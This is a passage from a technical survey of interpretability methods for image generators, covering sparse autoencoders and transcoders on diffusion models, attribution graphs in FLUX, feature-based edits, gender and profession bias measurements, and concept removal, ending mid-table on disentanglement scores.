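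The main baseline was an SAE trained on the six raw activations together. As expected, the new method explained less of the activations (47 percent, compared with 58 for the baseline) and more of the changes that the linear prediction missed (31 percent, compared with 18). In 64 percent of the new method's features, at least three fifths of the change occurred at one transition between steps, compared with 4 percent of the baseline's features. Part of that difference comes from measuring change relative to the linear prediction. With simple differences between steps, the figures were 59 and 37 percent.

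For a more independent test, Yeung and colleagues took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points during generation. They then used a linear classifier to identify the switch point from the changes in feature strengths, with a chance accuracy of 0.25.

| Training data for the SAE | Does one feature cover all steps? | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, best five features |
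|---|---|---|---|
| First activation and prediction errors, together | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Raw activations, together | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Prediction errors, separate SAE for each step | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Raw activations, one dictionary applied to each step | Yes | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Separate SAEs were the most accurate because each of their features belongs to one step, so an active feature identifies the time. The new method was clearly the best of the dictionaries that can follow a feature through the whole process. An earlier switch changes the image more, so the size of the change alone partly indicates when the switch happened. When Yeung and colleagues scaled all changes to the same size, the new method's accuracy rose to 0.54 and the raw baseline's fell to 0.27.

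Another experiment compared the method with a TIDE-style SAE on a diffusion transformer that generates images from category labels, with the label switched at one of three points. Using the best five features, the new method had an accuracy of 0.62 and the TIDE-style SAE 0.54, but this advantage disappeared after scaling. The size of the change was the best clue, giving an accuracy of 0.90 for the TIDE-style SAE without any information about which features had changed.

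Better timing did not lead to clearly better edits. When edits changed the image by the same amount, most differences between the SAE designs were within the margin of error, and adding the plain activation difference without an SAE worked about as well. Yeung and colleagues studied only one layer in each model and trained each version once.

### One dictionary for several blocks

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses a single dictionary for all 50 steps of SDXL and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. A small adapter for each block converts its updates to a common form before the encoder, and a step-dependent correction adjusts the feature strengths. Researchers can therefore follow a feature from one block to another without matching separate dictionaries.

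The shared dictionary left 40.0 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2 percent for four separate SAEs of the same width, and it had about a quarter as many parameters. But the separate SAEs used Surkov and colleagues' one-step setting without guidance, so the two figures are for different activations. Four separate SAEs trained on all 50 steps would be a fairer baseline.

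## Tracing how features produce one another

A sparse autoencoder might find one feature that activates on the word "dog" in the prompt and another that activates on dogs in the picture, but it does not show whether the first causes the second. Circuit tracing, a method from language model research, addresses this by splitting a feature's input into contributions from earlier features. In June 2026 Mazur and colleagues adapted it to FLUX.1-schnell and called the method DifFRACT.

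### Transcoders

The main obstacle is the MLP sublayer, which is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is in the token's vector. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the output if x₂ is 0, but raises it by 0.5 if x₂ is 1. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, so researchers have to measure its effect on features beyond the MLP separately for each input.

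A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that stands in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the idea for language models. A transcoder looks like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Feature i has a decoder direction dᵢ, as in an SAE, and an encoder vector eᵢ, which is its row of W_enc. Because it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, it directly contributes

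zᵢ · (dᵢᵀeⱼ)

to the input of feature j in a later layer, leaving aside attention and normalisation. The product dᵢᵀeⱼ comes from the trained weights alone, so it is the same for every input. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (2, −1), the product is 0.4, and an activation of 3 adds 1.2 to feature j's input. A negative product means that feature i suppresses feature j.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a language model, without knowing which were which, and found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

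Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for each stream in the first 16 double-stream blocks of FLUX.1-schnell. In tests on three blocks, transcoders reproduced the MLP's output as well as or slightly better than SAEs with a similar number of active features. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, the images kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail.

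Image features became more abstract in later blocks. In an early block, they were active on vertical edges or red regions. In a middle block, some were active on cats' eyes or hands holding objects, and others on the shadows or reflections of any object. In a late block, they were more often active on aspects of layout, such as the surface objects stand on. Text features instead shifted from recognisable phrases in the early block to mostly the end-of-text marker in the late one. These descriptions are based on 256 features per transcoder, selected for strong and reasonably frequent activation, so the features described may not be typical of the rest.

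### Splitting a feature's input exactly

Between two transcoders there are still attention and normalisation, which are also nonlinear. Mazur and colleagues deal with them as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did for language models. They run FLUX on one prompt, record the attention weights and the normalisation factors at one denoising step, and treat both as constants. They also record each transcoder's error and add it back. The resulting model gives the same output as FLUX for that prompt and step, apart from rounding, but a feature's input is now a plain sum:

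h − b = contributions of earlier features + errors + inputs

Here h is the feature's input before the ReLU, and b collects the constant terms. The "inputs" are the noisy image and the encoded prompt as they enter the first block. The contribution of an earlier feature with activation z and decoder direction d is

z · gᵀ(m ⊙ d)

where g is the gradient of h with respect to the residual stream after the earlier feature's block, m holds the factors by which that block scales its MLP output, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient passes through the frozen attention, so the formula also covers contributions from text features to image features.

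Mazur and colleagues split h rather than the activation because the ReLU would hide some of the contributions. If one feature contributes +5 and another −7, h is −2 and the activation is zero, although both features matter.

When the attention is frozen, the split shows what information attention carried from the prompt to the image, but not why it went there. In language models, Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the results essentially useless, because the interesting part of the computation was the choice of where to attend. Freezing the attention also makes each result specific to one prompt, unlike the fixed products dᵢᵀeⱼ.

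### Building and pruning one graph

An attribution graph starts from one target: a feature at one position, in one block, at one denoising step. To build it, Mazur and colleagues

1. run one backward pass from the target, which gives the contributions of all earlier features, errors and inputs, and drop those smaller than 0.001;
2. estimate how much each newly found feature influences the target, directly and through other features;
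3. run a backward pass from each of the 50 most influential ones to find their own sources;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have used 1,000 backward passes, then group the features they have not traced into additional error terms;
5. merge all the positions of the same feature by adding up its contributions;
6. remove the least influential features and connections.

The method measures influence by taking the absolute values of all contributions to a feature and scaling them into shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If feature A supplies 40 percent of the input to feature B, and B supplies 50 percent of the input to the target, this path gives A an influence of 0.2 on the target. A's total influence is the sum over all paths from A to the target. Pruning keeps the smallest set of features that covers 80 percent of the influence in each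 stream, then the connections that cover 98 percent of the influence that remains.

For the 51 image features the researchers traced, merging reduced the average graph from 10,640 vertices to 888, and pruning reduced it to 337. The number of connections fell from 1.8 million to about 21,000. The median graph took 40 minutes on an H100, a data centre graphics card. Since 21,000 connections are still too many to read, the researchers group related features by hand and look for a mechanism to test.

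In the pruned graphs of image features, earlier features account for only 46 percent of h − b on average. Error terms, whose origin the graph does not explain, account for another 30 percent. For text features, earlier features account for 84 percent and error terms for 3.5 percent. Each graph also explains only its target feature, not the finished image, because another 41 blocks follow the 16 with transcoders.

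The frozen model could work differently from FLUX, so Mazur and colleagues also tested the graphs on FLUX itself. For each of 86 graphs, they removed 30 influential features one at a time and measured how much the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues had found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The FLUX test compares only the sizes of the changes, so it does not check whether the graphs correctly distinguish features that activate others from features that suppress them.

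### From text to image over the denoising steps

To see how the graphs change during generation, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps. The text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent at the last. Connections between the two streams fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percent of all connections. They repeated the analysis on two models that use more steps, at matching noise levels, and the text stream's share was:

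| Noise level | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The high share at the start is expected, since the image tokens then contain only noise. By the time the share declines, the noisy image already contains the prompt's earlier contribution, which the graph counts as image input. The decline therefore does not mean that the prompt stops mattering for the result.

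An intervention led to the same conclusion. Mazur and colleagues intervene by multiplying a feature's activation by a number α. Setting α to −30 reverses the feature and makes it thirty times as strong, which is much more drastic than switching it off. Doing this to the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 26 of 36 images when applied during the first two steps, and from none when applied during the last two.

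### Dogs, cats and baseball bats

The cat experiment was one of ten in which people compared original and edited images without knowing which intervention they were seeing. Three annotators labelled five of the experiments, and one annotator labelled the rest. Mazur and colleagues chose the case studies by inspecting about 2,000 features and selecting phenomena that looked promising, so the results show what circuit tracing can find but don't measure how often it succeeds.

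In the graph of an image feature for cats, the researchers found a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. They suspected that this "dog suppressor" keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 12 dog prompts with three images each. Suppressing it alone never produced a cat, and suppressing only the ordinary dog features produced a cat in one of the 36 images (2.8 percent). Suppressing both produced a cat in 13 images (36.1 percent), even though each was suppressed less strongly (α of −20 and −30, compared with −60 for the single interventions).

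The difference is large, and an SAE's list of features would not have suggested the combination. However, the experiment did not pair the dog features with an unrelated text feature, so it does not show whether the suppressor itself was necessary. The first version of the paper reported that the combination worked on every seed tested, so the larger blind test also shows how much a few examples can overstate an effect.

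Another experiment separated a concept from its context. For prompts with a baseball bat, the concept feature is active on the words "baseball bat", and the graph also contains context features for words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the concept feature replaced or removed the bat in 45.8 percent of images. Suppressing the context features left a plain stick in 87.5 percent, according to the annotators. When a vision-language model rated the same images, the figure was only 37.5 percent, because the model still classified many of the sticks as bats. Suppressing the context features was more effective than suppressing the concept feature under both ratings, but the size of the effect depends on what counts as a bat.

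### The colour test

When a prompt asks for a normally red object in another colour, such as a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, FLUX often makes it red. In the graph of an image feature for red, the words for the object contribute positively to the feature, and the word for the requested colour contributes negatively. Mazur and colleagues therefore suppressed the red feature together with three text features from its graph that link the object to red.

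To find out whether the graph was necessary, they compared it with other ways of choosing the three companions. One rule took the features most active on the prompt, another took those whose activations differed most from their activations on a neutral prompt, and a third, co-activation, chose companions from activations over 48 prompts. Each set had four features, used α = −80, and was tested on eight prompts with 30 images per prompt.

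Graph selection gave the requested colour in 82.1 percent of images, compared with 76.7 percent for co-activation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Graph selection destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of images, and co-activation did so in 21.7 percent. One annotator assigned these labels. When the vision-language model rated the images instead, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was not significant.

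The same model also rated the results of repeating the test on the two other generators. The table covers images in which the object was red before the intervention. Each cell gives the share of these images in which the object took the requested colour, then the share in which it was destroyed.

| Features suppressed | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
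| Red feature only | 21.6% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 52.3% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Plus three by contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Plus three by co-activation | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| Plus three from the graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

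The best evidence for graph selection therefore comes from FLUX.1-dev, where it was clearly ahead on both measures. It was also ahead on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it destroyed a third of the objects. All the sets used the same strength, so the other rules might have preserved more objects at a gentler setting.

### Finding better controls, and features that do little

Graphs can also help find a more precise feature. A feature for reflections had one dominant source, a similar feature in the block before it. Suppressing either one removed or weakened the reflection in about half of 85 images. The water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of the 44 images where suppressing the earlier feature had this effect, but in only 18 of the 48 for the later feature. Suppressing two features that the graph ranked as unimportant left all 85 images unchanged.

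Some controls worked only within a narrow range. For prompts with a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, suppressing "left" and amplifying "right" with |α| = 10 moved the red object to the right half in 85 percent of images. Setting |α| to 3 almost never changed the composition, and setting it to 30 ruined most images.

Number features were less exact. On prompts for five objects, FLUX drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the feature for "three" lowered the average to 4.3, while amplifying those for "four", "five" and "seven" raised it to 5.5, 6.4 and 8.1. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the average further from five.

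For the prompt "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness that were active on words such as "without" and "empty". When Mazur and colleagues amplified these features, 12.5 percent of 80 images had no cat, compared with 8.75 percent with no intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80. They conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that this information does not reach the image stream. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, since a feature that is active on "without" need not represent that the cat should be absent.

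## What the features show about image models

Directions and features are useful for editing, and they are also evidence of what a generator has learned. Some findings come from a few example images, some from counts over many images, and some from interventions with measured results.

### From geometry to colour

In StyleGAN, early layers mostly control geometry, and late layers control colour and texture. SeFa's directions for cars follow this order, with rotation in the early layers, then shape, then colour in the late layers. Shen and Zhou describe a similar hierarchy in models of anime faces, scenes and streets.

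The evidence for what each group of layers controls is a set of example images. SeFa's annotators judged whether each direction was meaningful, not what it changed. They found more meaningful directions in later layers, with at most 15 of the top 50 in the first two layers, 18 to 28 in the next four, and 34 to 50 in the rest. These counts would fit a generator that has few ways to change geometry and many ways to change appearance. However, the last group contains the most layers, which may explain part of the increase.

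GANSpace orders directions by variance instead of by layer, and geometric changes again come first, within about the first 20 components. In the face model, the only geometric changes were rotations, which appeared in the first three components. No component moved the face sideways, which Härkönen and colleagues attribute to the careful alignment of the training photographs. The cat experiment supports this ordering, since randomising the first eight coordinates changed the pose but not the colours. However, the researchers judged the results by eye.

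The coarse grids of StyleGAN's early layers explain part of the order by layer. A U-Net goes from fine grids to coarse ones and back, so a layer's depth is a weaker guide to its role. Even so, style seems to depend on late layers there too, as with the colour and texture block of SDXL Turbo. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) switched off the cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion one at a time. Switching off up.1.1, in the second half of the U-Net, badly degraded objects, while switching off the next block, up.1.2, removed almost all of the images' artistic style. These are interventions, but the published results are again example images.

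### Layout early, style later

Diffusion models also build an image over a series of steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this process in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps, at the narrowest part of the U-Net and in one block on either side. Each SAE had 5,120 features and was trained on its block's updates for 200,000 captions.

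To test how early the layout of an image is settled, they

1. generated images from 40,000 other captions, and used pretrained networks to name and outline the objects in them;
2. gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline well enough;
3. took the strongest features at each location of a new image, and represented their names by a word embedding, a vector that captures a word's meaning;
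4. marked, for each noun in the prompt, the locations whose embedding was close to the noun's.

The marked area is a prediction of where the object will be in the finished image. Tinaz and colleagues scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area the prediction and the object share divided by the total area they cover. On 5,000 test prompts, features from the narrowest layer at the first step scored about 0.26. With that score, a predicted area the same size as the object would cover about 41 percent of it. At this first step, the model's own prediction of the clean image showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy stopped improving by about the middle of the process, partly because the reference outlines were imperfect. All three blocks contained information about the layout.

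An IoU of 0.26 is difficult to judge without a baseline, since many photographs have their subject in the middle. This is more of a concern because Stable Diffusion also runs without the prompt at each step, and features from that pass predicted the layout too, though less accurately. At the first step, this pass receives only noise. Either the noise partly determines where objects will go, or the predictions benefit from knowing where objects usually are. Consistent with the second explanation, Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in corners or along edges, whatever the image showed.

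Their interventions are better evidence. To force an object into one quadrant of the image, they took all the features with that object's name, added the features' decoder directions inside the quadrant and subtracted them everywhere else. They did this for ten objects, including a dog, a book and a car, and used a segmentation network to find where each object ended up. To change the style, they added the decoder direction of a single feature at every location. They tested three such features, for cartoons, beaches and paintings, on 1,000 prompts.

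| | Early steps | Middle steps | Final steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Perceptual change to the image (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Early-stage edits could move objects, but later ones could not. In one middle-stage attempt to move a book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into another book. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. But the middle-stage edits already distorted the images, so making them stronger would probably not have helped much.

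The style result is weaker. An edit counted as successful if it raised the CLIP similarity at all, so a meaningless change would succeed about half the time. The final steps could therefore score 78 percent with barely visible changes. The average gain in similarity is more informative, and it was about three times as large at the middle step as at either end. However, Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features by inspecting the middle step, then looked for counterparts at the other steps by comparing the features' names. The early edits may have failed because these counterparts were not style features.

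Cywiński and Deja provide independent support. They tried to identify an image's object or style from SAE features at each denoising step. Accuracy for styles tended to rise only from about step 30 of 100, which suggests that style features emerge later than object features. In FLUX.1, the declining contribution of the text stream also fits a process that settles the main content early.

The noise itself favours this order. When the weight aₜ in the mixing formula is 0.01, each pixel is 0.1 times the image plus 0.995 times the noise, so the noise is about ten times as strong. Averaging over an area of 64 by 64 pixels divides the noise by 64, to about 0.016, but leaves the area's average brightness at 0.1 times its original value. The network can therefore detect large bright and dark areas long before it can detect texture. Tinaz and colleagues also attribute the learned concepts mainly to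 the denoising task and not to the U-Net, so they expect their findings to apply to diffusion transformers.

### Side effects and refused edits

Some directions also change things that seem unrelated to the attribute. In Härkönen and colleagues' work, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more family-oriented put it in woods or on city streets. Turning a dog often opened its mouth. Moving a gender slider for faces to its masculine extreme made a microphone appear in front of the person. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that these links come from the training photographs, such as advertisements that show sports cars on empty roads.

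Other edits had little effect on certain images. A wrinkle slider aged adults but left children's faces almost unchanged. Sliders for makeup and lipstick worked on faces that looked female but did little to faces that looked male. Using sliders for masculinity and age together, Härkönen and colleagues could produce every combination except a masculine child.

The evidence for these side effects and failed edits consists of example images, without counts, and both have other possible explanations. A side effect can come from the search method, since principal components can mix attributes that vary independently. When an edit fails, another direction might still produce the image. Shen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that GANs learn correlations from their training data. They measured correlations among age, gender and eyeglasses and found similar patterns in the training photographs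 and the generated faces.

### Gender and profession

More recent studies have measured social biases in diffusion models. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, examined how h-space represents professions. Their directions come from prompts, so this is not a search without labels, but it uses the same internal space. They recorded the h-space activations for a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" and for versions that specified a man or a woman. Since activations normally vary from step to step, they used an adapter that lets the model predict the finished image in one step. For each profession, they then computed

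Δ = d(female, neutral) − d(male, neutral)

where d is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. They also generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them as male or female.

| Profession | Δ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Images classified as female | Δ, SDXL | Images classified as female |
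|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.000 | 58% | 0.011 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.009 | 42% | 0.017 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.014 | 12% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.015 | 25% | 0.040 | 10% |
| Farmer | 0.015 | 23% | 0.047 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.017 | 45% | 0.037 | 23% |
| Police officer | 0.030 | 10% | 0.062 | 7% |
| Engineer | 0.039 | 2% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Construction worker | 0.043 | 2% | 0.074 | 0% |
| Pilot | 0.047 | 2% | 0.092 | 0% |

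The rank correlation between Δ and the share of female images is −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.78 for SDXL. Chefs are the clearest exception, with few female images despite a small Δ. The results did not depend much on wording. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave values that correlated with the originals at 0.92, and using titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." gave 0.72. Δ is an average difference between distances in h-space, while the share of female images is a count that depends on CLIP, which may add biases of its own.

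SCALEX can also look for associations that nobody specified in advance. Zeng and colleagues computed h-space activations for 24,700 captions of food photographs and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. Most groups corresponded to types of food, such as soups or sandwiches, but one corresponded to square plates and another to rectangular plates. Adding the average activation of the square-plate group to a new image put the food on a square plate. However, the groups are based on captions, so they may partly reflect which details the captions mention.

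Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and tried to change the balance of the generated images. They trained an SAE without labels at the narrowest layer of the U-Net, then used a classifier for gender, age or race to select features. Let F be the classifier's probability for a class such as "male", s the feature strengths for an image, and s′ a set of baseline strengths. The score of feature i is

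(sᵢ − sᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at s′ + α(s − s′)

All features rise gradually from the baseline to their actual strengths, and a feature scores highly if its rise contributes a lot to the change in F. Shi and colleagues add up each feature's scores over 1,000 generated images per attribute. They then scale the highest-scoring features, or add a constant to them, until the classes are better balanced.

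They measure imbalance as the Euclidean distance between the actual class shares and equal shares. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p, this is √2 · |p − 0.5|.

| Model | Gender, before and after | Age, before and after | Race, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2, a face generator without prompts | 0.226 → 0.002 | 0.592 → 0.401 | 0.718 → 0.447 |
| Stable Diffusion, average over four occupations | 0.564 → 0.046 | 0.752 → 0.049 | 0.558 → 0.401 |

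For gender, the change is equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to an almost exactly even one in P2, and from 90–10 to about 53–47 in Stable Diffusion. Scores for race improved less, and other methods did better on race, reaching 0.317 in P2 and 0.175 in Stable Diffusion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are difficult to identify precisely.

A further test on P2 separated the contributions of the SAE and the classifier. Choosing SAE features by activation alone worsened the gender imbalance to 0.303. Using the classifier to choose ordinary neurons reduced the imbalance to 0.072 but harmed image quality, raising FID from 33.4 to 41.7. Using the classifier to choose SAE features reduced the imbalance to 0.002, with an FID of 31.9. The SAE features, which were found without labels, therefore made the edits cleaner, but choosing the relevant ones required labels.

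Individually, the selected features affected more specific attributes than "gender". Some controlled short hair or a moustache, and one that turned the face to the side was linked to both gender and age. These findings come from a manual analysis of example images. The balancing experiment measured the effect of intervening on the features, but it shows only that they can shift the proportions, not that they caused the original imbalance.

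### Separating objects from backgrounds

Voynov and Babenko's search of BigGAN found a direction that turns the background white while leaving the main object unchanged. BigGAN was trained on photographs with category labels but no object outlines. Its training set probably included many pictures of objects on plain white backgrounds, and a smooth path from ordinary pictures to these would remove the background.

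Voynov and Babenko used this direction to train a network for saliency detection, the task of marking the pixels that belong to the main object in a photograph. They

1. generated an image with BigGAN, then generated it again with the latent code shifted along the background direction;
2. labelled a pixel as background if its average brightness in the shifted image was at least 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as object otherwise;
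3. discarded images in which the object covered less than 5 percent or more than half of the area;
4. trained a U-Net to predict these labels from the original generated images.

To make the generated images resemble the test photographs, the researchers ran an ordinary image classifier on the training photographs of ECSSD, a standard saliency dataset. They generated images only from the quarter of BigGAN's categories that the classifier predicted most often.

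On ECSSD's test photographs, the network had a mean absolute error of 0.099. This is the average difference per pixel between the predicted mask and the correct one, where 1 means object and 0 means background. If an object covers a quarter of a photograph, an empty mask has an error of 0.25. The result was competitive with other methods that used category labels for whole images but no outlines.

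This is stronger evidence than a set of successful edits, because the network was tested on real photographs against correct masks. The direction must separate objects from backgrounds fairly reliably, or the labels would have been too noisy to learn from. It is less reliable for white objects, because their pixels can exceed the brightness threshold. Oldfield and colleagues found a "background" appearance in all five generators they tested, so the result is not specific to BigGAN.

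### Removing a concept

Cywiński and Deja developed SAeUron to stop Stable Diffusion from generating a chosen object or artistic style. Most earlier methods fine-tune the generator, which makes it hard to know what else has changed. SAeUron leaves the generator's weights unchanged and suppresses a few SAE features during generation. The numbers below come from the first version of the paper, dated January 2025.

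Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE on the object block, up.1.1, and one on the style block, up.1.2, using activations from all denoising steps. Each SAE has 20,480 features, of which 32 are active per location on average. To find the features for a concept, they generate images from prompts with and without it. At each denoising step, they score a feature by its share of the total activation in images with the concept minus its share in images without it, much as Surkov and colleagues did for transfers. A feature that supplies 3 percent of the total activation in images of cats and 0.1 percent in other images scores 0.029. A general fur feature that supplies 2 percent and 1.5 percent scores only 0.005. They also exclude features that are active unusually often.

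During generation, the method multiplies the selected features by a negative number wherever they are more active than average. The multiplier is −1 for styles and between −1 and −30 for objects, so the method reverses the features instead of setting them to zero.

The table compares SAeUron with ESD and SalUn, two methods that fine-tune the generator, on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks how often the removed concept is no longer recognisable and how often the remaining styles and objects still are.

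| | SAeUron | ESD | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 96.8% | 98.6% | 86.3% |
| Other styles preserved | 98.7% | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| Objects preserved | 98.1% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Object removed | 84.2% | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Other objects preserved | 90.1% | 55.8% | 96.4% |
| Styles preserved | 76.8% | 44.2% | 99.6% |

SAeUron was the best of ten methods at removing styles, averaged over the three measures. It was second to SalUn at removing objects, with larger side effects. After it removed an object, the classifier recognised the requested style in only 77 percent of images. Large multipliers may be one reason, since objects such as cats and horses needed values of −20 or −30. The method also slows generation by about 10 percent.

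The SAE can remove a concept reliably only if its training data included that concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles, it removed those styles in 99.8 percent of cases and the others in 51 percent. Trying to remove a style left out of training also did more damage to the remaining styles, which the classifier recognised 67 percent of the time.

Cywiński and Deja then attacked the method with prompts optimised to bring the removed concept back. The attack had little effect on the removal of styles. For objects, the measured success of the removal fell considerably, but they argue that this drop is misleading. When an object is missing and nothing has replaced it, the classifier's label is close to random, and the attack counts as successful if any attempt gets the right label. The average CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233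 to 0.240 after successful attacks, which supports their explanation.

SAeUron uses one feature per style and an average of 1.9 per object at each denoising step. These low numbers follow from the three cut-offs that Cywiński and Deja chose, which select exactly one, two or three of the 20,480 features, so they do not show that the model stores a concept in one or two features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises SAeUron, arguing that training without labels can spread a concept over several features and make it harder to remove. SAEmnesia uses labels during SAE training to tie concepts to specific features. In Cywiński and Deja's own results, even randomly chosen SAE features identified the object in an image much better than chance. This fits the criticism, because it shows that information about objects extends well beyond the features that SAeUron suppresses.

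## Testing whether a discovered feature is real

Calling a direction "age" implies that age is a separate factor in the images and that the search has isolated it. Theory limits how far unlabelled images can support this claim, so researchers need other kinds of evidence.

### What unlabelled images cannot determine

Suppose every picture of a face results from a few independent factors, such as age and smile. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover these factors from the pictures alone without further assumptions. They showed that for any latent vector z with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every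 coordinate of z.

The simplest example is a two-dimensional Gaussian, with z₁ for age and z₂ for smile. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The density of z depends only on z₁² + z₂². Rotating z by 45° to get ẑ leaves this sum unchanged, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent Gaussians. If z is the latent code of a GAN with generator G, rotating ẑ back to z before applying G gives a second generator that makes the same pictures. Raising z₁ by 1 in G only ages the face, while raising ẑ₁ by 1 in the second generator raises both age and smile by 0.71. A method that has only the pictures must give the same answer for both generators, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

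The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as two coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here we can stretch each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24), while the centre (0.5, 0.5) ends up where it started. Raising only the first coordinate from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore changes both new coordinates.

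Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that discovery can work in practice, but a method needs assumptions about the model, so that it settles on one solution, and about the data, so that this solution matches the true factors. A pretrained generator can supply the assumptions about the model, because a search can use its weights as well as its images. For example, if we put a rotation R in front of the generator's first layer, SeFa's matrix A becomes AR and each singular vector n becomes Rᵀn. The resulting change is AR·Rᵀn = An, as before, so the rotation has no effect on SeFa's edits.

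SeFa still relies on an assumption about the data, because it finds the true factors only if their effects are perpendicular and differ in strength. We can't confirm this from the weights, so testing such assumptions requires experiments.

### Scores on images with known factors

Some datasets consist of pictures of simple objects in which researchers set every factor themselves, such as shape, colour, size and viewing angle. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, used four of them to check whether directions match the true factors. For each dataset, they

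1. trained StyleGAN2 on the images without giving it the factors;
2. found ten perpendicular directions in W with one of the search methods;
3. generated 500,000 images and trained an encoder to predict, from each image, the position of its w along the ten directions;
4. ran the encoder on the original images and compared its ten numbers with the known factors.

Their main score was the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, MIG takes the factor's mutual information with each of the ten numbers, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the factor's entropy. The average over all factors is 1 if each factor has one number that fully determines it and no other number carries information about it. In the rotation example, the score is 0 because both coordinates carry equal information about age. The score also drops when a method misses a factor, as SeFa missed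 eyeglasses in PGGAN.

Khrulkov and colleagues tested GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's search, and a new method called DeepSpectral, which takes the singular vectors of the Jacobian of the map from W to a deeper layer, computed at one fixed point. *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Tao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on three of the datasets and added a new method, DisCo. DisCo trains the directions and the encoder together with a contrastive loss, plus a term that rewards encodings in which each direction changes only one number.

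The table gives average MIG scores. Where there are two numbers, the first is from Khrulkov and colleagues and the second from Ren and colleagues.

| Method | Cars3D (3 factors) | 3D Shapes (6 factors) | MPI3D (7 factors) | Isaac3D (9 factors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
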